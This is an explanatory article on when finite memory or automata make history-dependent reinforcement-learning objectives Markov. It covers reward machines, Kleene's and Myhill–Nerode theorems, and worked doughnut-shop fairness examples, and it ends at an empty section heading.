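# History-dependent objectives and finite automata: when a finite memory makes an objective Markov

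## History-dependent objectives and finite automata: the background

A history-dependent objective scores an agent on what has happened so far, not just on its current state. For example, a robot that brings coffee deserves credit if somebody asked for it, and whether a shipment of vaccine is fair may depend on who got the earlier shipments. Standard methods for planning and reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward) cannot handle such objectives directly, because they assume that reward depends only on the current state. The usual solution is to give the agent a small memory, update it at every step by a fixed rule, and treat the state and memory together as the new state. A finite memory is enough only when the objective depends on patterns in the history that a finite automaton can recognise, a class long established in the theory of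 computation.

### Decision processes and the Bellman equation

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts under uncertainty. It consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$. At each step the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives the reward for that transition. A finite sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t$ that ends in a state is a history, and an infinite sequence of this form is a run.

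A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case it looks only at the current state, though in general it may look at the whole history. The agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected discounted return,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $\gamma$ lies below 1, so that later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value.

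The reward in this definition is Markov, which *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines as depending only on the most recent transition. For a function on whole histories, "Markov" is slightly stricter and means that the function depends only on the last state. The difference doesn't matter, because one can always copy the latest transition into the state.

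Standard methods need the Markov property because of the Bellman equation, which the best achievable values satisfy:

$$v^*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, v^*(s')\bigr].$$

The equation can give each state a single value because the possible futures from a state $s$, their probabilities and their rewards don't depend on how the agent reached $s$. A problem with a thousand states therefore has a thousand unknowns, no matter how long the agent acts. There is also always an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state, a classical result that Gaon and Brafman (2020) take as their starting point in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*.

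When the reward depends on history, two histories can end in the same state and yet have different best continuations, so $v^*(s)$ has no single right value. Gaon and Brafman describe a coffee robot whose learning algorithm ignores this. Depending on how often people ask for coffee and how large the penalty is for making it, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never, regardless of requests. As an invented example, suppose making a cup carries a penalty of 0.3 and brings a reward of 1 only if someone has asked for it, and half of the robot's visits to the kitchen follow a request. The learner, whose state records only "in the kitchen", averages over visits with and without a request, gets 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per visit for making coffee, and so always makes it. If only one visit in five follows a request, the average drops to −0.1 and the robot never makes any. A robot that stored one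 extra bit (request outstanding or not) could make coffee only when asked, and would average 0.35 per visit when half the visits follow a request and 0.14 when one in five does.

One could give up on the Bellman equation and search directly over policies that map histories to actions. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), the paper that set up this problem for decision-theoretic planning, reject this approach because it takes far too much computation. With two actions and a single environment state, there are $2^t$ histories of length $t$, which is more than a billion by step 30. Putting the complete history into the state leads to the same growth. But the relevant part of the history may be tiny. One bit is enough to record whether some condition has ever held, however long the history grows. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove found it hard to choose a good set of things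 to store, and doing it by hand took "considerable cleverness".

### Three kinds of objective

An objective function $U$ gives every history a value. How that value counts towards the agent's score is a separate choice, and it strongly affects how much memory the agent needs.

The agent may collect a value at every step. The reward after each transition is then $U$ evaluated on the history so far, and the discounted rewards are added up. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) motivates this with two plans for shipping 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 to each country every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under both plans, so a score computed only at the end is the same for both, while a monthly score ranks the second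 higher.

An objective may also assign a utility only to the finished trajectory. Alamdari and colleagues call the fairness version of this long-term fairness, and point out that it is formally a special case of scoring at every step, in which every score except the last is discarded. A discounted sum is a different special case, and results for one do not automatically carry over to the other.

When a task never finishes, the natural objective is a set of acceptable infinite runs, and a policy's score is the probability that it produces a run in the set. One such objective is "Each customer is served again and again, forever", and no finite history can settle whether the agent has met it. Linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", is a common way to write such sets. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives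 by the rankings of policies they can produce. They proved that linear temporal logic and reward machines (a kind of automaton that gives rewards, defined below) can each express tasks that the other cannot. So there is no general way to translate a reward at every step into a condition on runs, or the reverse, without loss.

The main theorem about finite memory concerns the value of $U$ at every step. A small example of this kind is enough for most purposes.

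### A doughnut server and two rules

Alamdari and colleagues use a doughnut shop that bakes one doughnut per step. Their main version has five customers, each at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut is wasted if the server picks someone who is absent. A smaller shop with two customers, A and B, who are always at the counter, is easier to follow. At each step, the server gives one of them a doughnut, so the environment has a single state and two actions. Every history ends in that state, so a Markov $U$ would have to be constant, and fairness has to be judged from who was served in the past.

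Write $a$ for a step in which A gets the doughnut and $b$ for a step in which B does. Call A's count minus B's count the gap; its size is what matters for fairness. Two rules look almost equally simple:

- Rule 1: the size of the gap has never exceeded 2.
- Rule 2: the counts are equal now.

Let $U_1$ be 1 on histories that satisfy rule 1 and 0 on the rest, and define $U_2$ from rule 2 in the same way.

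| Doughnuts so far | Gap now | Largest gap size so far | $U_1$ | $U_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $abba$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $aaab$ | +2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $aaabbb$ | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Under Rule 1, once A has been three doughnuts ahead, nothing the server does later brings $U_1$ back to 1. Under Rule 2, any earlier imbalance stops mattering as soon as the counts are level again.

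### Strings, regular expressions and automata

To use the theory of computation, we turn histories into strings whose alphabet is the set of all pairs (action, next state). Since the starting state is fixed, we can drop it, so the history $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2$ becomes the two-letter string $(a_0, s_1)(a_1, s_2)$. The doughnut shop has only two such pairs, the letters $a$ and $b$. A language is a set of strings, so any objective function splits the strings into languages, one for each value it takes. The question about memory then becomes a question about those languages.

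A regular expression is a formula for a language. The basic expressions stand for the empty set, the empty string $\varepsilon$, and single letters. Three operations build larger ones: a choice between two expressions ($x \mid y$), one expression followed by another ($xy$), and any number of repetitions, including none ($x^*$). So $(a \mid b)^* a$ describes the histories in which A got the latest doughnut. The expression $(ab \mid ba)^*$ describes those in which the server works in pairs, one doughnut for each customer in either order. A language is regular if some regular expression describes it. (The search patterns in many programming languages have extra features that go beyond this definition.)

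A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads a string one letter at a time and then accepts or rejects it. It has a finite set of states $Q$, an alphabet $\Sigma$, a transition function $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ that gives exactly one next state for each state and letter, a starting state $q_0$, and a set $F$ of accepting states. The DFA accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole string.

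Rule 1 has a DFA with six states: the five permitted gaps from −2 to +2, and a failure state. It starts at 0, and every state except failure is accepting. The whole transition function fits on three lines:

```
on a:      -2 → -1 →  0 → +1 → +2 → fail
on b:      +2 → +1 →  0 → -1 → -2 → fail
on either: fail → fail
```

On the string $abaab$, the machine starts at 0, moves through +1, 0, +1, +2 and +1, and accepts. On $aaabbb$, it enters the failure state at the third letter and stays there, although the string contains equal numbers of $a$ and $b$. Even after a million doughnuts, the server needs to store only the current state, which is one of six. That state omits the number of doughnuts and almost everything about their order, but checking rule 1 doesn't require this information.

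The obvious design for rule 2 is the same line of gaps with only 0 accepting. But rule 2 has no point of no return, so we must replace the failure state with a state for +3, another for +4, and so on without end. That rules out the obvious design but not necessarily a cleverer one, since some languages that seem to require unlimited counting don't. For example, a five-state DFA can check the rule "the server has switched from A to B exactly as often as from B to A", even though the rule seems to need two counters. Switches in the two directions must alternate, so the numbers are equal exactly when the first and latest doughnuts went to the same customer, or when there have been no doughnuts.

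Kleene's theorem states that some regular expression describes a language if and only if some DFA accepts it. This is not obvious, because regular expressions and DFAs look very different. The mathematician Stephen Kleene came to the subject through idealised networks of neurons. In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951), he asked which kinds of events such a network could respond to by firing a particular neuron and, more generally, which kinds a finite automaton could respond to by entering one of certain states.

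The translation from automaton to expression is short enough to do by hand for rule 1. The method, which the lecture notes for the University of Chicago's *CMSC 28000* present, removes the automaton's states one after another and writes the lost detours onto the arrows that remain, until a single arrow carries the whole expression. The failure state can go at once, since no accepted string passes through it. Next comes +2. One can enter it only from +1, by $a$, and leave it (without failing) only by $b$, so removing it leaves a loop $ab$ at +1. With +1 removed too, a trip from 0 to the right and back spells $a(ab)^*b$, and by symmetry a trip to the left and back spells $b(ba)^*a$. Histories that keep to rule 1 and end with level counts are repetitions of such trips. Others stop partway through a trip, and a tail takes care of those:

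$$\bigl(a(ab)^*b \;\mid\; b(ba)^*a\bigr)^* \;\bigl(\varepsilon \;\mid\; a(ab)^*(\varepsilon \mid a) \;\mid\; b(ba)^*(\varepsilon \mid b)\bigr).$$

Removing the states in another order can give a different expression for the same language. Few people would have written this one from scratch, which is a reason to start from the automaton when a rule is about running totals.

The opposite translation works by induction on the number of operators in the expression, as in lecture notes from the University of Illinois. Each operator combines smaller automata. For "x followed by y", notes from the University of Waterloo connect each accepting state of the first automaton to the start state of the second with a move that consumes no letter. The result may allow several next states for one letter. The subset construction then turns it into a DFA whose states are sets of the old states.

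### Outputs and reward machines

A DFA either accepts or rejects its input, but an objective function may take more than two values. The simplest extension attaches an output to every state. For example, the six-state automaton could output 0 at gap 0, −1 at gaps of size 1, −2 at gaps of size 2 and −10 at failure, and the output after each step would be the value of a graded fairness objective. An automaton with outputs on its states is called a Moore machine. If the outputs are on the transitions, so that they depend on the latest letter as well as the state, it is called a Mealy machine.

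A reward machine is an automaton of this type that outputs rewards. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) settled on a definition with a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a (possibly empty) set of terminal states at which the task ends, a transition function, and a function that assigns an ordinary Markov reward function $R(s, a, s')$ to each non-terminal machine state. The agent receives rewards from the function for the current machine state. In the "simple" version, the machine outputs a number that depends on its state and the latest input.

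Reward machines also read labels instead of raw states. A robot that can make four moves among 100 grid cells already has 400 pairs of action and next state, and almost none of them matter to a rule about coffee. The designer therefore names a few events and supplies a labelling function, which maps each transition to a label, the set of named events that hold at that step. In the office example of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the label contains "coffee" and then moves to a second state. From there, the label "office" ends the task with a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward.

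The reward for walking into the office depends on the past, so it is not Markov over the environment's states. It is Markov over pairs of environment state and machine state, and any standard algorithm can work with those pairs. A machine with a single state can reproduce any ordinary Markov reward, so the format covers those rewards too. Using pairs multiplies the size of the state space by up to the number of machine states. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) remark in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* that in practice this number is far smaller than the number of environment states.

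### Origins

In planning, this subject began with Bacchus and colleagues, who introduced decision processes in which the environment is Markov and the reward is not. They wrote rewards as formulas in a temporal logic about the past, with operators such as "previously", "once" and "since", because they held that an agent should earn rewards for what has already happened. Their algorithm used the formulas to determine which facts about the past each state had to include, then built an equivalent MDP. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They proposed giving the learner the automaton itself instead of a reward function it could only query. That first version attached rewards to the machine's transitions, as does some recent work, such as *RM-VLM* (2026).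 *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) drops the labels and gives each transition a logical condition on the raw environment state. Alamdari and colleagues coined the term "value-regular" in 2024 for a function on histories that takes finitely many values, each on a regular set of histories. They proved that these are exactly the functions that a finite memory can make Markov.

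## The equivalence theorem: which objectives finite memory can make Markov

Finite memory works for value-regular functions and for no others. To prove that it works for these functions, we build a memory from automata. For the converse, we build automata from a memory. The proof is short and relies on two definitions.

Alamdari and colleagues define a memory augmentation as a triple $\langle M, m_{\text{init}}, \mu \rangle$, where $M$ is a finite set of memory states, $m_{\text{init}}$ is the starting one, and $\mu: M \times A \times S \to M$ is the update function. When the agent takes action $a_t$ and the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$, the memory moves to

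$$m_{t+1} = \mu(m_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The old state $s_t$ is not an input to $\mu$, so if something about it is going to matter later, $m_t$ must already contain it. The augmented process has the pairs $(s, m)$ as its states, and its dynamics are those of the original environment:

$$P'\bigl((s', m') \mid (s, m), a\bigr) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } m' = \mu(m, a, s') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

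The objective $U$ defines a function $U'$ on histories of pairs, which ignores the memory entries and returns the value of the underlying history. $U'$ is Markov if there is a function $u$ on pairs such that every history that ends in $(s, m)$ and whose memory follows $\mu$ has the value $u(s, m)$. Without the condition that the memory follows $\mu$, any history could end in any memory state, and no memory would help.

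The other definition concerns $U$ alone, with histories written as strings of (action, next state) letters. $U$ is value-regular if there is a finite set $V$ that contains all its values and if, for each $v$ in $V$, the language

$$L_v = \{\sigma \in (A \times S)^* : U(s_{\text{init}}, \sigma) = v\}$$

is regular. In the paper, $U$ returns a vector with one entry per stakeholder, but the proof works for values of any kind. The two theorems are converses:

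- Theorem 5.4: if $U$ is value-regular, some memory augmentation makes $U'$ Markov.
- Theorem 5.5: if some memory augmentation makes $U'$ Markov, $U$ is value-regular.

### From automata to a memory

Let $V = \{v_1, \dots, v_k\}$. Each language $L_{v_i}$ is regular, so by Kleene's theorem some DFA accepts it. Call its states $Q_i$, its transition function $\delta_i$, its starting state $q_i^0$ and its accepting states $F_i$. Now run all $k$ automata in parallel on the same letters, and let the memory be the list of their current states:

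$$M = Q_1 \times \dots \times Q_k, \qquad m_{\text{init}} = (q_1^0, \dots, q_k^0),$$

$$\mu\bigl((q_1, \dots, q_k), a, s'\bigr) = \bigl(\delta_1(q_1, (a, s')), \dots, \delta_k(q_k, (a, s'))\bigr).$$

$M$ is finite because it is a product of finitely many finite sets. The current value of $U$ is $v_i$, where $i$ is the index of the automaton that is in an accepting state.

This only works if exactly one automaton accepts at any time. That holds because $U$ gives each history exactly one value in $V$, so the history's string is in exactly one of the languages. Some lists of states in $M$ may contain no accepting state, or several, but no string leads to those lists, so $u$ can take any value on them. This completes the proof of Theorem 5.4.

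Rule 1 for the doughnut shop (the size of the gap has never exceeded 2) shows how much of $M$ can go unused. The DFA for value 1 is the rule's six-state machine, and the DFA for value 0 is the same machine with failure as its only accepting state. The two DFAs run as follows on the string $aabaab$.

| String so far | DFA for value 1 | DFA for value 0 | Which accepts | $U_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
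| none | 0 | 0 | value 1 | 1 |
| $a$ | +1 | +1 | value 1 | 1 |
| $aa$ | +2 | +2 | value 1 | 1 |
| $aab$ | +1 | +1 | value 1 | 1 |
| $aaba$ | +2 | +2 | value 1 | 1 |
| $aabaa$ | fail | fail | value 0 | 0 |
| $aabaab$ | fail | fail | value 0 | 0 |

The product has 36 pairs, but the two machines start in the same state and make the same move on every letter, so only the six pairs with equal entries are reachable. The others, such as (+1, −2), can be removed. The graded version of rule 1, with values 0, −1, −2 and −10, needs four such machines and has $6^4 = 1296$ combinations, of which again only six are reachable. One of the $k$ automata can always be omitted, because if all the others reject, the value must be the remaining one. A single DFA is therefore enough when there are two values. Even after these reductions, the memory need not be the smallest possible.

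*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with more than one environment state. A proposition $p$ is false in state $s_0$ and true in state $s_1$, and the agent earns a reward only the first time $p$ becomes true. A DFA with three states (*waiting*, *now*, *after*) accepts exactly the rewarded histories. Combining these with the two environment states gives six pairs, but the agent can't be in $s_1$ while the DFA is in *waiting*, or in $s_0$ while it is in *now*. That leaves four pairs, the same as the number of states in the paper's equivalent MDP.

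*Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) is an earlier use of parallel automata in planning. The designer writes a list of formulas in a temporal logic that can express every regular language, and attaches a reward to each. Each formula gets its own DFA. If several DFAs accept at the same step (the robot has delivered coffee and also closed the door), the agent collects the sum of their rewards. A list of $m$ formulas gives at most $2^m$ different sums. The histories that earn a given sum form a language built from regular languages with "and", "or" and "not", so that language is also regular. Every reward function of this form is therefore value-regular.

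### From a memory back to automata

For Theorem 5.5, suppose that a memory augmentation makes $U'$ Markov, with $u(s, m)$ as the value at each pair. There are only $|S| \times |M|$ pairs, so $U$ has at most that many values. For each value $v$, build a DFA as follows:

- its states are the pairs $(s, m)$, and it starts at $(s_{\text{init}}, m_{\text{init}})$;
- on the letter $(a, s')$, it moves from $(s, m)$ to $(s', \mu(m, a, s'))$;
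- its accepting states are the pairs with $u(s, m) = v$.

After reading a history's string, this DFA's state is the pair of the history's last state and the current memory state. This holds for the empty string by the choice of starting state. If it holds after $t$ letters, the next letter $(a, s')$ updates the pair as the augmented process does, so it holds after $t + 1$. Hence the DFA accepts a string exactly when $u$ gives $v$ at the last pair, which is when $U$ gives the history the value $v$. So $L_v$ is regular, and the theorem follows.

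Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) write in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* that reward machines can typically express only regular languages, which leaves out behaviour such as counting. Theorem 5.5 shows that this restriction applies to finite memory of any design, not just to reward machines. It also shows that finite memory can count up to a fixed limit or in a cycle (for example, to track whether the shop has handed out a whole number of dozens), but cannot keep an unbounded count.

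The theorem also covers a recurrent neural network running on a digital computer, because the network's internal numbers have finite precision. The network that Alamdari and colleagues tested as a substitute for explicit memory has 256 such numbers. At 32 bits each, they allow up to $2^{8192}$ memory states. With that many states, the theorem still holds but has little practical relevance, and the difficulty is finding a good update rule through training.

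The mathematics is older than its use for decision processes. Kedlaya (2005), in *Finite automata and algebraic extensions of function fields*, cites as a textbook result that an automaton with outputs on its states can compute a function on strings if and only if, for each output, the strings that produce it form a regular language. *Weighted Tree Automata* (2022) contains a version for tree-shaped inputs. Alamdari and colleagues connected this result to when a history-dependent objective becomes Markov.

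### What the proof needs

Building a memory from automata requires that the objective take only finitely many values and that the histories assigned each value form a regular language. Building the automata from a memory requires finitely many environment states, finitely many memory states, and a deterministic memory update. Both constructions treat every string over $A \times S$ as a possible history.

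Even when the histories with each value form a regular language, a finite memory is not enough if the objective takes infinitely many values. For example, let $U$ be the number of doughnuts that A has received. For any fixed $n$, the histories with value $n$ form the regular language $(b^*a)^n b^*$, but there are infinitely many values and a finite memory cannot tell them all apart. *Finite-image property of weighted tree automata over past-finite monotonic strong bimonoids* (2021) recalls a general result about weighted automata, which put numbers on their transitions, multiply them along each path and add the products. If the weights are natural numbers, the strings with any given output form a regular language, however many outputs there are.

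It is easier to make the opposite mistake of inferring that a finite automaton can encode a reward function just because the function has finitely many values. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) makes this inference about the reward functions it considers. Rule 2 (the counts are equal now) is a counterexample with just two values. Suppose a memory with $N$ states could track it. Among the $N + 1$ histories in which A has 0, 1, …, $N$ doughnuts and B has none, two must leave the memory in the same state, say those with $i$ and $j$ doughnuts. Now give B $i$ doughnuts in each case. The memory states are still the same, but the counts are equal only in the first case, so no function of the memory can be right about both.

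The inference is sound if episodes have a maximum length, because then there are only finitely many histories, and every finite language is regular. Alamdari and colleagues make a similar point about practice, and their main experiment depends on it. The reward there is the sum of $\log(\text{count} + 1)$ over five customers, which has no upper bound if the shop runs forever, so it is not value-regular. But an episode lasts 100 steps, and the memory stores the five counts. There are 96,560,646 ways for five counts to add up to at most 100, which is finite but very large, and the main experiments use a neural network instead of a table. The version that uses a table has three customers and 12 steps, which gives only 455 combinations. A cap on length makes any objective trackable in principle, but the memory needed can grow very quickly with the cap.

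Whether a finite memory is enough also depends on which function one tests. A vector of doughnut counts is not value-regular, but the agent may receive a reward computed from that vector, and Alamdari and colleagues point out that only this composite function needs to be Markov. If the reward is 1 whenever the total is a multiple of twelve and 0 otherwise, a memory with twelve states is enough, even though the counts grow without bound.

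Theorem 5.5 can fail when there are infinitely many environment states. For example, if the state is a temperature and $U$ returns it, $U$ is Markov without any memory but has infinitely many values. Theorem 5.4 still holds as long as "regular" means that an automaton with finitely many states accepts the language, whatever the size of the alphabet. Most of Theorem 5.5 can also be recovered. If $U$ has finitely many values, the automaton can store the pair (current value, memory state) instead of (environment state, memory state), because $\mu$ does not depend on the old environment state. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* uses machines of this kind, which read raw environment states but have finitely many states of their own, with at most one transition possible at a time. If the set of memory states were infinite, the theorem would be trivial, because the memory could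 store the entire history and make any function Markov.

Random updates don't help if the memory must always give the right value. Fixing one possible outcome of each random update in advance gives a deterministic memory that is also always right. If mistakes are possible, the value is not a function of state and memory. For example, a stored bit that flips by accident with probability 1% at each step is correct only about 57% of the time after 100 steps.

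Ordinary reward machines output a fixed number, so they can encode only deterministic rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out this restriction and generalises the machines to remove it. The theorem can still apply to noisy rewards if $U$ stands for the probability distribution of the reward given the history, since the proof does not require the values to be numbers.

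### Histories that the environment cannot produce

The last condition, that the memory must be right on every string, is stricter than necessary, because only strings that can occur matter. Suppose A and B stand in a queue with A in front, the server can only serve the person in front, and whoever gets a doughnut goes to the back. Let $a$ be the letter in which A gets a doughnut and B comes to the front, and $b$ the reverse. The only possible strings are $a$, $ab$, $aba$, $abab$ and so on. On these, the counts are equal after every even number of doughnuts, so a single bit that flips at each step can track rule 2. The environment state already contains this bit, because the counts are equal exactly when A is in front. Rule 2 is still not value-regular, because the definition also covers strings such as $aaabbb$, which cannot occur here.

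We can derive a more practical version of the theorem, which Alamdari and colleagues do not state. A history is feasible if all its transitions have positive probability, and $F$ is the set of strings of feasible histories. $F$ is always regular, because a DFA can recognize it using only the environment states and a dead state. On the letter $(a, s')$, the DFA moves from $s$ to $s'$ if $P(s' \mid s, a) > 0$ and otherwise to the dead state, where it stays. Every state except the dead one accepts. The claim is that some finite memory gives the right value after every feasible history if and only if $U$ has finitely many values on $F$ and, for each such value $v$, the language $F_v = F \cap L_v$ is regular.

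We first assume that the languages $F_v$ are regular and finite in number. We define a new function that agrees with $U$ on $F$ and has a dummy value everywhere else. Its languages are the $F_v$ and the complement of $F$, which is regular because swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of a DFA for $F$ gives a DFA for its complement. The new function is therefore value-regular, so some memory tracks it by Theorem 5.4. That memory tracks $U$ on feasible histories.

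For the converse, suppose a memory and a function $u$ give the correct value on every feasible history. Let $\tilde{U}$ assign to every history, feasible or not, the value of $u$ at its last pair. The memory makes $\tilde{U}$ Markov by construction, so $\tilde{U}$ is value-regular by Theorem 5.5. Each $F_v$ is the intersection of $F$ with the language on which $\tilde{U}$ has the value $v$. Both of these languages are regular, so $F_v$ is regular.

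In the queue, the set of feasible strings is $F = (ab)^*(\varepsilon \mid a)$. The strings in $F$ with equal numbers of $a$ and $b$ form the regular language $(ab)^*$, and those with unequal numbers form the regular language $(ab)^*a$.

The parts of this argument appear elsewhere. Kedlaya uses the same dummy value for strings that are not valid expansions of a number. *On the algebraicity of generalized power series* (2015) and *Generalization of automatic sequences for numeration systems on a regular language* both contain the corresponding fact for automata whose inputs come from a fixed regular language. Restricting attention to feasible histories is standard in planning. For an MDP to count as equivalent to the original problem, Thiébaux and colleagues and Brafman and colleagues require the rewards to match only along feasible sequences.

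The restriction also affects what a learner can recover from experience. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, note that several reward machines can encode the same rewards and differ only on label sequences that the environment does not permit. In a typical run on their driving task, their algorithm inferred a machine that differed from the true one but was equivalent to it on every label sequence that could arise.

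Testing an objective over all strings can therefore produce a false failure but not a false pass. If $U$ is value-regular over all strings, it is also value-regular on the feasible ones. If $U$ fails, it may still be value-regular on the feasible strings, so it is worth checking whether the strings that cause the failure can occur. If some transition probabilities are unknown, it is safe to treat the doubtful transitions as possible, because a memory that is correct on extra histories is still correct on the feasible ones.

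### Tracking an objective and acting well

The theorem concerns the function $U$ and doesn't settle how much memory good behaviour requires. In the original shop, where the server can serve either customer at any time, rule 2 is not value-regular even on feasible histories. But a server who earns $U_2$ at each step can get the highest discounted sum by alternating between customers, which requires remembering only who was served last. The counts can't be equal after an odd number of doughnuts, so the best possible result is a reward of 1 after every even number, and alternating achieves this. The benchmark for optimal play in the doughnut experiments of Alamdari and colleagues is also a hard-coded rule of taking turns, which doesn't need the full counts.

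A Markov $U$ also doesn't guarantee that an agent can act well without memory, because that depends on how the values combine into a score. If the score is a discounted sum, the agent doesn't need memory. But if the agent succeeds only when its values add up to exactly ten by the end, it has to keep track of the total, however simple $U$ is.

The unlimited counter for rule 2 becomes necessary when the server must act well from any starting point. If a predecessor has given A forty doughnuts in a row, the new server has to give B exactly forty before starting to alternate. Such a run can be any length, so no fixed amount of memory is always enough.

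## Testing an objective and finding the smallest memory

In the argument against rule 2 (the counts are equal now), we added the same further doughnuts to two histories and compared the results. The same comparison can test any objective. It also gives the number of states the smallest automaton needs, and a standard algorithm can shrink a larger automaton to that size.

### Continuation-equivalent histories

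We again treat histories as strings of (action, next state) letters. Two histories $x$ and $y$ are continuation-equivalent, written $x \sim y$, if

$$U(xz) = U(yz) \quad \text{for every string } z.$$

The string $z$ may be empty, so equivalent histories have the same value now as well as later. If some $z$ gives different values, that $z$ separates $x$ and $y$. The relation sorts all histories into classes, and $U$ is value-regular exactly when there are finitely many classes.

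This follows from a theorem about single languages that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957. For a language $L$, the Nerode relation holds between strings $x$ and $y$ if, for every string $z$, $xz$ and $yz$ are both in $L$ or both outside it. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, as presented in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), $L$ is regular if and only if its Nerode relation has finitely many equivalence classes.

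To apply it, we use $U$ to split the strings into one language $L_v$ for each value $v$. Two strings have the same value exactly when every $L_v$ contains both or neither. So $x \sim y$ if and only if $x$ and $y$ are Nerode-equivalent for every $L_v$.

- Suppose $U$ is value-regular with $k$ values. By the theorem, the Nerode relation of the $i$-th language has a finite number $n_i$ of classes. A history's class under $\sim$ depends only on which of these classes it belongs to for each $i$, so there are at most $n_1 n_2 \cdots n_k$ classes.
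- Suppose $\sim$ has $N$ classes. Taking $z$ to be empty shows that $U$ is constant on each class, so it has at most $N$ values. Equivalent histories are also Nerode-related for every $L_v$, so each Nerode relation has at most $N$ classes, and each $L_v$ is regular.

The classes are also the states of an automaton that computes $U$. The automaton starts in the class of the empty string. Reading the letter $\sigma$ moves it from the class of $x$ to the class of $x\sigma$, and its output in the class of $x$ is $U(x)$. The move doesn't depend on which member of the class we pick. If $x \sim y$, then $x\sigma \sim y\sigma$, because continuing $x\sigma$ with a string $z$ is the same as continuing $x$ with $\sigma z$.

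No automaton with outputs on its states can compute $U$ with fewer states. If $x$ and $y$ lead such an automaton to the same state, its outputs agree after every continuation, so $x \sim y$. Histories from different classes must therefore lead to different states. If an automaton has exactly as many states as there are classes, it has one state per class and is the same as the automaton above, except perhaps for the names of its states. *Moore machines duality* (Peyrière, 2021) describes a simple algorithm for finding this smallest machine and uses it to give an elementary proof that the smallest automaton exists and is unique.

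### Verdicts on the doughnut rules

Rule 1 (the size of the gap has never exceeded 2) has six classes. Histories that have broken the rule are all equivalent, because their value is 0 whatever happens next. Histories that have kept to the rule are equivalent if they have the same gap, since the gap alone determines which continuations will break it. That gives at most six classes, and a separating continuation for each pair shows that there are no fewer. Some examples:

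| Histories | Gaps | Separating continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none and $a$ | 0 and +1 | $aa$ | breaks the rule only after $a$ |
| $a$ and $aa$ | +1 and +2 | $a$ | breaks the rule only after $aa$ |
| none and $b$ | 0 and −1 | $bb$ | breaks the rule only after $b$ |
| $aa$ and $bb$ | +2 and −2 | $a$ | breaks the rule only after $aa$ |
| $aa$ and $aaab$ | +2 and +2 | empty | $aaab$ has already broken the rule |

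If two histories have kept to the rule and the larger of their gaps is $g$, giving A $3 - g$ more doughnuts separates them. So the six-state DFA for rule 1 is the smallest possible.

Rule 2 has infinitely many classes, one for each integer difference between A's count and B's. If B has had no doughnuts in either of two histories, and A has had $n$ in the first and a different number $m$ in the second, then giving B $n$ doughnuts makes the counts equal only in the first. So no two of the histories $a, aa, aaa, \dots$ are equivalent.

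Now let $U$ be 1 when the gap is divisible by 3. The gap is still unbounded, but $U$ depends only on its remainder modulo 3. The next remainder depends only on the current one and who gets the next doughnut, so there are at most three classes. The empty continuation separates remainder 0 from the others, and one doughnut for B separates remainder 1 from remainder 2. The smallest automaton therefore has three states, half as many as for rule 1.

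Proving that an objective fails the test requires an infinite list of histories and, for each pair of them, a continuation that separates the two. To prove that it passes, one proposes a finite summary of the history and checks that the summary determines the current value and, together with the next letter, the next summary. No algorithm can decide whether $U$ passes for every computable $U$. The test applies only to values of finite histories, because for sets of infinite runs, finitely many classes do not guarantee that an automaton exists.

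The same reasoning works for checking a memory designed by hand. Alamdari and colleagues tried several designs, including one that stores each count minus the smallest count. In their simulated bank, which grants loans to two groups of applicants, the fairness reward is minus the absolute difference between the groups' loan totals. Subtracting the smaller total from both leaves the difference unchanged, so this memory keeps everything the fairness reward depends on. In a 40-step episode with at most one loan per step, it reduces 861 possible pairs of totals to 81. In the doughnut experiment, the reward is the sum of $\log(\text{count} + 1)$, and the same design loses information that affects it. The memory stores all zeros both when nobody has had a doughnut and when all five customers have had one, although the sum is 0 in the first case and about 3.47 in the second. The reward is therefore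 no longer a function of state and memory, though the server might still choose well, since the memory records who has had the fewest.

### Episodes with a maximum length

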